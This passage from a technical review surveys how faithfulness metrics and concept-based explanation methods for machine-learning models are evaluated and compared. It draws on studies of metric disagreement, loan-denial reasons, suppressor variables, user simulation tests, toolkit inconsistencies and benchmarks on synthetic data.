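A constructed example shows that metrics can disagree but not that they often do. Tomsett and colleagues investigated this in 2020 for saliency maps, which are attributions for images. Shanklin and colleagues report that Tomsett's team used reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and found that the metrics did not all measure the same notion of fidelity.

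Selbæk and Hammer (2026) report more recent numbers in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, where they propose their own metric. They reason that a good description of a model should let you rebuild the model's predictions. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add the effects up and check how closely the total matches the model on unseen data.

They applied this to four explanation methods: LIME, SHAP (a widely used method based on Shapley values), partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects. The last two draw a curve for each feature showing how the prediction changes with the feature's value. They used 13 real tabular datasets, four families of models and 20 random splits of each dataset, which gave 1,040 combinations in which to rank the four methods.

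Within a cell, the ranking by the new metric had an average correlation of 0.452 with the ranking by faithfulness correlation and 0.433 with the ranking by infidelity. (Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features with baseline values and measures how closely the drops in output track the summed importance scores.) In a ranking of four methods, the correlation is 0.4 if the winner by one metric comes third by the other and the remaining methods keep their order. That is better than chance but not much help in choosing a method. Both figures compare an established metric with the new one, so they don't measure how closely faithfulness correlation and infidelity agree.

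Low agreement alone doesn't show which metric is wrong. Selbæk and Hammer therefore damaged good explanations to make pairs in which they knew which explanation was better. They either added noise to an explanation's curves or shuffled the values along each curve, which kept the sizes of the effects but assigned them to the wrong feature values. For example, a shuffled explanation of house prices might assign the effect of a large garden to a small one.

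Faithfulness correlation ranked the intact explanation above the damaged one 98.0% of the time on average, and the new metric did so 96.7% of the time, a difference too small to separate them. Infidelity ranked the intact explanation higher 96.2% of the time under heavy noise but only 34.7% of the time on shuffled curves, which is worse than chance. Complexity and sparseness, two measures of how concentrated an explanation is on a few features, ranked damaged explanations above intact ones about two-thirds of the time. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but software packages often list them alongside metrics that are meant to.

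Selbæk and Hammer suggest that infidelity mostly responds to the sizes of the scores, which shuffling preserves. A mismatch in units may also contribute. The infidelity formula multiplies each score by the change in its feature, as if the score were a slope, but a SHAP score is the feature's contribution to the output. For a model that outputs $2x$, the slope is 2, while the contribution of $x = 3$ relative to zero is 6. Anyone who treats that 6 as a slope will predict too large a change, even though 6 is the correct contribution.

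The damage test has its own bias, as Selbæk and Hammer point out. It damages curves, and the new metric is computed from curves, so a test that damaged the importance scores directly might rank the metrics differently. Still, a faithfulness metric that usually scores a shuffled explanation above the original is hard to defend.

### What does a rationale claim?

Shanklin and colleagues instead think many of the metrics disagree because an explanation such as "excellent lobster, rude waiter" is too vague to be right or wrong. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness checks, or that those words are enough for the prediction, which sufficiency checks. A list of importance scores is just as ambiguous. It could be a forecast of what happens when features change, only a ranking, or a way to pick out the top few.

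To make the differences explicit, they write each metric in a common form, the faithfulness functional:

$$\mathrm{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega; s)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation and $\omega$ is a comparison between the original input and an altered one. The symbol $\nu$ stands for the rule that generates the comparisons, $\ell$ for the rule that judges the model's response to each, and $\mathcal{A}$ for the way of combining the judgements into one number. Together, these three choices make up the specification $\Sigma$. Four of the metrics look like this:

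| Metric | Altered input ($\nu$) | Judgement ($\ell$) | Combination ($\mathcal{A}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Text without the rationale | Drop in the score, larger is better | Average (of one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Drop in the score, smaller is better | Average (of one comparison) |
| Infidelity | Random changes | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop | Average |
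| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features replaced | Predicted drop paired with actual drop | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues express eight metrics in this form and show that each reconstruction ranks explanations exactly as the original metric does. ROAR doesn't fit because it retrains the model, while the functional is defined for a fixed model.

Shanklin and colleagues then consider why the metrics might disagree. People might have competing ideas of what faithfulness is, share one idea but fill in its details differently, or agree on the details too but measure the same quantity with different errors. If measurement error were the cause, better procedures would make the metrics converge. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the main cause is the difference in details. All eight metrics score an explanation by the model's response to altered inputs, but they differ in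 what they alter and which responses they test for. The three-word review supports this reading, since every probability there was known exactly and the rankings were still reversed.

On this view, there is no reason to expect a single correct faithfulness metric for rationales and attributions, and the choice of specification should depend on the use. A concept-based explanation leaves less to specify, because "bad food lowers the rating by two stars" already includes the change and its size.

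This diagnosis doesn't explain every failure. The damaged explanations in Selbæk and Hammer's test suggest that a metric can also be bad at testing the claim it is supposed to test. A developer who gets conflicting scores has to work out whether the metrics test different claims or one of them tests its claim badly.

### A denied loan

Shanklin and colleagues try their approach on a case where the law settles some of the details. In the United States, a creditor that denies someone a loan must send a notice with the "principal reasons". According to the official interpretation of the rules, these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Two purposes of the notice are to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct errors or improve their applications, and an innocuous but false reason would defeat both.

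Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons to give for a denial when a machine-learning model makes the decision, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors such as credit history. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one by one to the denied applicant's values, repeating this for every possible order. A factor's share is the average change it causes in the model's output, and the factors with the largest shares go into the notice. This is one way to calculate Shapley values.

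Using the procedure as a faithfulness metric involves choosing a reference profile. The bank's researchers illustrated it with an applicant at the 75th percentile, a favourable level, on every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue that someone who only just qualified would suit the notice better, because the rejected applicant wants to know what fell short of approval. One of the official examples of a permitted method supports them, since it compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, so the choice is fairly clear.

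Factors that interact are harder to handle with these tests. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Improvement from correcting this factor alone |
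|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The procedure splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting the utilisation figure alone would improve the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

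Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't always work either. Suppose the model adds a penalty if at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor appears to have no effect, although together they account for the whole penalty. Shanklin and colleagues find no rule in the law that decides between the two approaches and leave the matter open.

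In this case, the approach gives a definite reason to prefer one reference profile over another, which a general-purpose metric can't do. But an important choice remained unsettled even with a statute, an official interpretation and a known purpose. Most research papers that compare explanation methods have much less guidance, often only a dataset and a classifier that nobody uses.

### Defining the problem first

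In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state the problem formally, with an objective criterion for a correct answer, before designing a method. They object that many popular methods are defined only by their algorithms. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, doesn't say which features would be correct to highlight, so whatever LIME highlights counts as important by definition.

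They also consider faithfulness to the model insufficient for many uses of explanations, such as finding faults in data, making scientific discoveries or choosing what to change in the world. Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, inputs that improve a prediction without being related to the answer themselves. Suppose a disease affects blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but blood pressure also rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading. An explanation that gives age a high score may then lead a doctor to mistake age for a sign of the disease.

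Their simplest example has two inputs and a correct answer $Y$. The second input, $X_2$, is unrelated to $Y$, and the first is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the inputs and recovers $Y$ exactly. If $Y = 3$ and $X_2 = 2$, then $X_1 = 1$ and the model outputs 1 + 2 = 3. Replacing $X_2$ with zero lowers the output to 1, so a deletion test would rate $X_2$ as very important.

But if $X_2$ had really been 0, $X_1$ would have been 3 and the output would still have been 3. Changing $X_2$ in the world has no effect on the model's output, because $X_1$ also changes and cancels the difference. The deletion test changed $X_2$ but kept $X_1$ at a value it would never have had with $X_2$ at 0, which is the same problem as in the earlier example of the lobster and the dessert.

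Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for explanations with these wider purposes. Any feature a method marks as important should be statistically associated with the correct answer. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all fail this requirement, and so does pixel flipping, a deletion test for images. To test methods against such a requirement, researchers need data where the important features are known, for example because they were planted, as in *GECOBench*.

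Chen and colleagues' distinction between learning about the world and explaining the model applies here too. The explanation that misleads the doctor is correct for an engineer who wants to know what happens if the age field is blank. Haufe and colleagues accept that different uses call for different criteria, which puts them close to Shanklin and colleagues. The disagreement is over what an explanation has to match. The faithfulness functional depends only on the model's responses, whereas the association requirement also depends on the true answer and how the data arose.

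Shanklin and colleagues offer more practical advice to someone who must choose a metric today, because the existing metrics fit into their framework. Haufe and colleagues have the stronger case about new methods, because a developer who hasn't said what the scores mean can always find a metric that makes them look good, and choosing a different test later can't fully fix that.

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 17% proposed a new evaluation metric, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These percentages are approximate, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of only 25 answers. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers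 and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

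## Why methods were evaluated one at a time

Most of the concept-based explanation methods in use by 2022 did not produce statements like "bad food lowers the rating by two stars", which are easy to check once someone has rewritten the review. When Abraham and colleagues set out to compare the methods, one returned a percentage, another returned shares of credit, and two could only predict what would happen if a review stopped mentioning food altogether. The methods also had different requirements, from a list of the classifier's predictions to control over its training.

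### What five methods return

In a classifier built on a language model like BERT, the language model turns a review into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and a small final layer turns the representation into a probability for each rating. TCAV, ConceptSHAP, INLP and CausaLM all work on the representation, but the S-Learner does not use it.

TCAV (short for "testing with concept activation vectors") comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The user collects some examples that contain a concept and some that don't, and a simple linear classifier learns to tell their representations apart. The direction that separates the two groups, $v_C$, then stands for the concept. For a review with representation $h$, TCAV computes

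$$\nabla f_k(h) \cdot v_C$$

where $f_k$ is the classifier's score for rating $k$. This is a sensitivity, the rate at which the score rises as the representation moves a tiny step in the concept's direction. The final output is the share of test inputs with a positive sensitivity. If 80 out of 100 reviews have one for food and five stars, the output is 80%. The user can choose the concept after the classifier has finished training, which makes the method convenient.

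*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConceptSHAP, which measures how much each concept contributes to the completeness of a set of concepts. Completeness is the share of the classifier's accuracy, above random guessing, that remains when the classifier can use only the concepts in the set. Suppose food alone preserves 70%, service alone 40%, and both together 90% (the numbers are invented). ConceptSHAP divides the 90% using Shapley values, which average what each concept adds over all the orders in which the concepts can be added. Food adds 70 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes after service, so its credit is 60%. Service adds 40 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after food, so its credit is 30%. The method also searches for a suitable set of concepts by itself.

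*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove protected attributes, such as gender, from representations, not to explain models. A linear classifier learns to predict the attribute, and a projection then removes the direction the classifier used. Other directions usually still carry some of the information, so the procedure repeats with a new linear classifier. On restaurant reviews, Abraham and colleagues ran ten rounds, and the linear classifiers did no better than guessing after four or five. The explanation is the model's output on the cleaned representation minus its output on the original. A nonlinear classifier might still detect the concept, because INLP removes only linear traces.

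CausaLM, from Feder and colleagues, changes the language model itself. Additional training pushes the model towards representations from which the chosen concept can't be predicted, while a control task preserves information about a likely confounder. To measure the effect of food on ratings, for example, one could remove information about food and preserve information about service. A new final layer learns to predict ratings from the new representations, and the explanation is the new classifier's output minus the original's.

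The S-Learner comes from research on treatment effects, where *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) named it. The "S" stands for "single", according to *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022), because one model predicts the outcome from the treatment and everything else known about a case. The estimated effect is the model's prediction with the treatment minus its prediction without it. Abraham and colleagues treated the classifier's output as the outcome and fitted a logistic regression to predict it from the concept labels. Changing only the food label then gives an estimate of the effect of food. A linear version, fitted to the 200 invented reviews in the worked example, would recover the correct food effect of 2.0 stars instead of 2.6, because it gives food and service separate weights.

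| Method | Access to the classifier | Concept labels | Change it can describe | Confounder control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Weights | Examples with and without the concept | A small step towards the concept | No | One linear classifier per concept |
| ConceptSHAP | Weights | None in the original version | None, only shares of credit | No | A small network for every subset of concepts |
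| INLP | Weights | For fitting | Removal | No | Several linear classifiers per concept |
| CausaLM | Training procedure | For fitting | Removal | Yes, for chosen concepts | Retraining a language model for each concept |
| S-Learner | Outputs only | All concepts, for fitting and for each new review | Any change of label | Yes, for labelled concepts | One regression |

These differences restrict who can use each method. Someone who can only send reviews to a company's classifier and read the predictions could run the S-Learner but none of the others. But the S-Learner requires labels for what each new review says about every concept. Abraham and colleagues predicted those labels with further classifiers, so a wrong estimate could result from a labelling error. The S-Learner also gives the same answer for any two reviews with the same labels, however differently they are written.

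The computation required can also grow faster for some methods than for others. Four concepts have 15 non-empty subsets, which is manageable for ConceptSHAP, but 20 concepts have more than a million.

### Subtracting a share of credit from a change in output

Suppose a classifier judges whether reviews are positive, and rewriting one review to say the food was bad lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.99 to 0.01, a change of −0.98. If the S-Learner predicted a change of −0.90, its error is 0.08. ConceptSHAP gave food a credit of 60%, but its error can't be calculated this way, because the 60% is a share of accuracy across many reviews and the −0.98 is a change in probability for one review.

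No conversion rate would fix this. Suppose a second classifier computes the same internal scores but divides them all by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It is less confident, so the same rewrite lowers its probability from 0.60 to 0.40, a change of only −0.20. But it chooses the same class as the first classifier for every review, so its accuracy with any set of concepts is also the same. ConceptSHAP therefore gives food the same 60% credit for both classifiers, even though the rewrite's effects on them differ by a factor of almost five.

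To compare the methods anyway, Abraham and colleagues adapted them to return a predicted change for each review. For ConceptSHAP, they replaced accuracy with class probabilities and supplied labelled concepts instead of letting it find its own. The comparison therefore did not test its search for concepts, a large part of what Yeh and colleagues had proposed.

Abraham and colleagues dropped TCAV's percentage and used the sensitivities directly, an option that the original paper had mentioned. They scaled the sensitivities to between −1 and 1 with the hyperbolic tangent, since the true effects are differences between probabilities. The function turns a sensitivity of 2 into 0.96 and a sensitivity of 4 into 0.999, so a twofold difference almost disappears. They also counted both praise and criticism of the food as examples of the concept. The resulting direction separates reviews that mention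 food from reviews that don't, and the output is the same whether the food is supposed to get better or worse.

CausaLM originally averaged its effects over a dataset, but skipping the averaging step gives an estimate for each review. Even so, CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. In the toy lobster review, removal lowers the rating by one star, while bad food would lower it by two, so even a perfect estimate of removal would understate the effect of bad food by one star.

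The common scale seems to have favoured the S-Learner, which already compared two settings of a concept and so needed the least conversion. But the scale isn't arbitrary, because someone who asks how much the food mattered usually wants to know what the classifier would have done with different food, and a method that can't be turned into such a prediction is very hard to check. A poor score might still reflect the conversion rather than the method, and the researchers who developed TCAV or ConceptSHAP could reasonably object to being judged on a version they didn't design.

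The same problem arises with other types of explanation. In *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023) note that researchers measure fidelity differently for different types of method, where fidelity is how well an explanation mimics the model. For a method that builds a simple stand-in model, fidelity means how often the stand-in and the original make the same prediction, but this measure can't be used for a method that only highlights pixels, because such a method makes no predictions.

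### How papers tested their own methods

For a long time, many papers did not test their explanations with any measurement. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Another 58% reported some quantitative evaluation and 22% ran a user study; some did both. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies involved experts in the relevant field.

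Evaluation had been less common in earlier work. Nauta and colleagues cite a review of 190 studies up to 2017, only 21% of which contained any evaluation beyond toy examples. In their own sample, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the years.

The quantitative evaluations were often narrow. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that an explanation might have, such as correctness, compactness and stability, and 73 papers measured only one of them. This was often coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe about the subject. Coherence is close to plausibility, so a paper could report careful numbers without testing whether its explanations were faithful.

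More recent papers do compare methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 74% of explainability papers in 2023 and 2024 claimed to benchmark against existing methods. This figure may be slightly high, since the only alternative in the question was to claim an approach "completely distinct from existing paradigms". Even so, researchers no longer mostly test methods in isolation. But they can choose different rival methods, data and metrics for each paper, so if one paper finds that A beats B and another finds that C beats D, a reader still can't tell whether A beats C.

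Researchers also have many metrics to choose from. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) collected 362 publications that introduced or used automatic metrics and sorted them into 41 groups, but found no agreed standard. For concept-based explanations, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) describes measures that seem to overlap, which makes it hard to choose between them.

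### Agreement between methods

Without reference answers, researchers can still check whether explanation methods agree. Nauta and colleagues list ten papers that did this, and Abraham and colleagues say that most earlier comparisons correlated one method's performance with another's.

The worked example shows why agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Two methods that both compare groups of observed reviews would agree perfectly and share the same error, and adding more methods with the same weakness wouldn't help. A method that held the other concept fixed would look like the outlier, even though it would be the only correct one.

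Explanation methods do share weaknesses in practice. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) points out that many of the most popular methods highlight suppressor variables, such as background pixels that a model can use to judge how bright a photograph is. These methods would agree with each other and all mislead someone who wants to know which parts of a picture are related to the answer.

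Disagreement between methods is slightly more informative. If two methods give different estimates of the same effect for the same review, at least one is wrong, but we still don't know which. And two methods that answer different questions may disagree and both be right.

### Asking people to predict the model

Another approach avoids the problem of incompatible outputs by giving the explanations to people. In a forward simulation test, participants see inputs with explanations and try to predict what the model will do. The percentage of correct predictions can then serve as a common score for a heatmap, a list of words and a share of credit. Hase and Bansal used this test in 2020 to study which explanations help people predict a model's behaviour.

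In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with explanations whose quality was known in advance. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve contained a planted peak (class A) or valley (class B), hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A heatmap marked the part of the curve that mattered. For one group the heatmap was in exactly the right place, and for the others the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the planted feature. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback.

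| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Correctness mattered, since the groups at 70% and 55% correctness did worse than the group with perfect heatmaps. But the results did not show whether 85% was worse than 100%, and they showed no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%. If these had been four competing explanation methods, 200 participants would not have been enough to rank them all.

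The top row also shows that the score depends on more than faithfulness. Those heatmaps were perfect by construction, but many participants still scored close to chance. Some curves may have been ambiguous even to someone who knew the rule, but other participants in the same group did very well. A low score can therefore mean that the explanation was wrong or that the reader couldn't use it. The same explanation might score differently with other readers or more practice.

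A high score can also mislead, because an explanation can reveal the model's decision without reflecting how the model made it, like the highlights that Jacovi and Goldberg imagined. If an explanation always marked the left half of class A curves and the right half of class B curves, people would soon predict every decision correctly. Baer and colleagues prevented this by placing the peaks and valleys at random, independently of the class, but this independence isn't guaranteed with real explanation methods. Some participants in their study also predicted the decisions well while describing the wrong pattern.

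The test is still useful, because an explanation that nobody can use fails for most purposes, and deletion metrics would never detect that failure. Nauta and colleagues report a further objection from critics of user studies, who argue that such studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect over ones that better reflect the network.

Running the test on many methods and models also takes many participants. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, call human studies of this kind "notoriously difficult to enact" and use language models in place of people. The language models ranked concept-based methods consistently. Using them solves the problem of scale, but the scores reflect how useful an explanation is to a language model.

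### Toolkits and leaderboards

By the end of 2022, researchers could download software that computed many of the metrics. In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) found 17 such toolkits with 86 metrics between them. Most of the metrics were for feature attributions and heatmaps. Only five toolkits included datasets with known correct explanations, and only three offered a benchmark for comparing methods.

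Le and colleagues also checked whether different toolkits give the same result for the same metric. They took one picture of a handwritten digit, explained a classifier's prediction with three methods and computed infidelity, where lower is better, using the default settings of each implementation:

| Implementation | Integrated gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
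| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four rank the methods in the same order, which is reassuring, although the comparison uses only one picture. But the gaps between the methods' scores vary widely. Saliency is about 5% worse than GradientShap in Captum and about 209 times worse in Quantus. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to different default ways of altering the input. A reader who finds an infidelity score of 5,000 in one paper and 3 in another can't conclude anything about the two methods without knowing the software and its settings.

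Clark and colleagues note that most earlier benchmarks cover only the methods their creators chose, and that comparing two methods from separate benchmarks is difficult. A leaderboard could solve this by running every method under the same conditions. EXACT, the platform they built, was meant to let researchers submit code for a new method and receive a score against known answers. In 2024 it was a prototype tested on one family of synthetic images, and benchmarks for text were still planned.

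Toolkits have probably made reporting numbers more common, but they have not produced a standard comparison. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 35.3% had used quantitative metrics to check whether their explanations were correct, while 44.1% had compared them with expert knowledge. Another 23.5% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Those who used feature attribution named 16 different techniques.

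### Known causes and guesses about incentives

Two well-documented reasons for the lack of comparison are the missing interventional data and the methods' incompatible outputs, as shown by the conversions that Abraham and colleagues had to make. Nauta and colleagues also found that some papers skipped quantitative evaluation on the grounds that their models were interpretable by design. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports the same argument, along with claims that an explanation was obviously understandable because it was short or in plain language.

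Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 mentioned human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those had tested an explanation with people. That is 0.7% of the total, far below the 22% that Nauta and colleagues found and the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found. The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text.

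The reason researchers run so few of these studies is less certain. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that user studies are expensive and slow, but they describe this as anecdotal. Baer and colleagues paid each participant £3.00, or £600 in total, which isn't much for a research group. Studies with doctors or loan officers would cost far more, so expense may explain the shortage of expert studies better than the shortage of studies in general.

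In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 77% of papers presented a new method as their main contribution. This could be because the system rewards new methods over careful comparisons, or simply because researchers thought the existing methods were bad and wanted better ones. Researchers may also choose tests that their own method will pass, but to check this, someone would have to rerun the published comparisons with metrics and rival methods that those researchers didn't pick.

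The evidence about the people who use the methods is slightly better. In the same survey, 52.9% of practitioners said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because it was rigorously researched and tested. These numbers are rough, since there were only 34 respondents, but they suggest that developers who want a method to be widely used may gain more from documenting it well than from proving it accurate.

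## 2019 to 2022: comparisons on synthetic and simplified data

A few researchers did compare explanation methods with each other before 2022. Abraham and colleagues cite three such attempts and object that they worked "only with synthetic, simplified datasets", had no unified approach to evaluation and did not try to give others a benchmark. Two of the three are the work by Goyal and colleagues that introduced the causal concept effect and the work by Feder and colleagues that introduced CausaLM. The other is *Evaluating Explanations* by Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), which scores explanations by how much they help one model imitate another. The objection fits only part of their data:

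| Study | Inputs | Source of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | Drawings of coloured bars | Redrawing the bar in the other colour |
| | Handwritten digits in colour | Recolouring the digit |
| | Photographs of rooms, some with an object pasted in | Adding or leaving out the object |
| | Photographs of celebrities | An image generator that changes the hair colour |
| Feder and colleagues | Real reviews (effect of adjectives) | Software that deletes the adjectives |
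| | Real reviews (effect of topics) | None |
| | Sentences from templates (effects of gender and race) | Swapping names and pronouns |
| Pruthi and colleagues | Real film reviews and real questions | None |

### Recolouring bars and editing faces

Each picture in the simplest dataset from Goyal and colleagues shows one bar, which a classifier labels as horizontal or vertical. The bar's colour, red or green, is the concept. The program that drew the picture can redraw it in the other colour with everything else unchanged, so the researchers could calculate the exact effect of colour on the classifier. They then varied how strongly colour correlated with direction in the training pictures.

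When 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green, the network still learned to ignore colour, given enough training data. Colour's true effect was therefore zero, but TCAV gave it a score of 1.0, the highest possible. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation caused this error. Another possible reason is that TCAV's score counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so even negligible sensitivities can produce a score of 1.0 if they are all positive.

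Their own method trains a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on the classifier's training pictures. One version generates both pictures of a pair, which differ only in the concept. The other starts from a real picture and generates a counterpart with the concept changed. The table compares both versions with TCAV and with the simple method of subtracting the average outputs of two observed groups. "60/40" means that 60% of one class and 40% of the other have the concept.

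| Data | Split | Reference | Two generated pictures | One real, one generated | Observed groups | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60/40 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99/1 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60/40 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99/1 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces | 60/40 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Faces | 99/1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

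A simple calculation approximately reproduces the 0.21 in the first row. With classes of equal size, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green bars are horizontal. A classifier that looks only at direction will therefore output "horizontal" 20 percentage points more often for red bars, and comparing the two groups makes this difference look like an effect of colour.

For the room pictures, the researchers pasted the same object, at the same size and position, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They picked these two classes because classifiers easily confuse them. With classes that were easier to tell apart, classifiers tended not to use the object, so there was no effect to measure.

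For the faces, the classifier sorts real photographs into men and women, and the concept is blonde hair. Nobody can rerun the process that produced a celebrity's photograph, so Goyal and colleagues changed the hair with StarGAN, another image generator, and treated the result as an approximate reference. This is much weaker evidence. On bars and rooms with a 99/1 split, the version of their method that edits a real picture found only about half of the true effect. On faces it nearly matched the reference, 0.51 against 0.52. The method may work better on faces, but StarGAN also edits real pictures, so both generators could miss the same part of the effect and still agree.

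Goyal and colleagues suggested two sanity checks for cases without an exact reference and ran them on the coloured digits. The first uses a concept that must matter, here the digit itself, which should have a large effect and had one of 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2. The second uses a dummy concept assigned at random, which should have almost no effect and had one of 0.003. They point out that a generator that fails these checks is probably badly wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong.

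### Deleting adjectives and swapping names

Feder and colleagues started from real reviews of films and products, which a classifier built on BERT sorted into positive and negative. To measure the effect of adjectives, they had software find and delete every adjective, turning "It's a lovely table" into "It's a table". (The paper gives the size of its combined collection as 10,000 reviews, but the training, development and test sets it lists add up to 58,000.)

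They had no similar method for topics, because removing a review's topic means rewriting the whole review. Instead, they checked whether the estimates looked reasonable. In the version of the data with no added bias, the estimated effect of a film topic was 0.207 on film reviews and 0.140 on electronics reviews, so it was at least larger on film reviews, as expected.

For gender and race, Feder and colleagues extended an existing collection of template sentences designed to detect bias. The classifier predicts the mood of the person in each sentence. The original sentences were so short that a classifier could memorise which emotion word went with which mood, so the team added places, relatives, days and filler sentences. This produced 33,738 sentences from 42 templates. They describe the dataset as "still synthetic and somewhat unrealistic". In "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym",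 changing "Sara" and "she" to "Dan" and "he" changes the gender, and changing "Sara" to "Nia" changes the race.

They trained classifiers on balanced data and on data where the concept was correlated with the correct answer. These are the results for the balanced and the most strongly correlated versions:

| Concept | Data | Reference | CausaLM | Observed groups | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
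| Adjectives | Balanced | 0.397 | 0.385 | 0.010 | not tested |
| Adjectives | Correlated | 0.634 | 0.603 | 0.126 | not tested |
| Gender | Balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender | Correlated | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race | Balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race | Correlated | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

CausaLM was within 0.04 of the reference every time. INLP was far too high, possibly because it removes information about other concepts along with the one it targets. (The paper prints a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.014 for the 0.080 in the table, so at least one of those numbers is probably a misprint.)

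In the column for observed groups, the estimates are too low in seven of nine experiments, although Goyal and colleagues found that this method overestimates effects. Much of the difference may come from the formulas. Feder and colleagues calculate the reference by summing the absolute changes in the class probabilities for each text, then averaging over the texts. The group comparison averages first and takes absolute values afterwards, so changes in opposite directions cancel.

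Suppose that deleting the adjectives lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.7 for a happy review and raises it from 0.1 to 0.3 for an unhappy one. Each review's probabilities change by a total of 0.4 across the two classes, so the reference effect is 0.4. But the average probability of "positive" is 0.5 both before and after, so a comparison of averages gives zero, even though nothing is confounded. CausaLM, like the reference, takes the absolute value of the change for each text, which gives it an advantage over the group comparison that is unrelated to causal reasoning. INLP's estimates use the same formula as CausaLM's, so the comparison between those two is fairer.

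### Explanations as teaching material

In the test by Pruthi and colleagues, a "teacher" model labels some texts and a "student" model learns to predict the teacher's labels. Some students also get explanations of those labels during training. No student gets explanations in the final test, so an explanation can't help by giving away the answer, which is a weakness of many forward simulation tests. The score is the share of new texts on which the two models agree:

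$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\right]$$

where $f_S(x)$ and $f_T(x)$ are the predictions of student and teacher for text $x$, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if they match and 0 if not. A method is good if its explanations raise this score above that of a student who got none.

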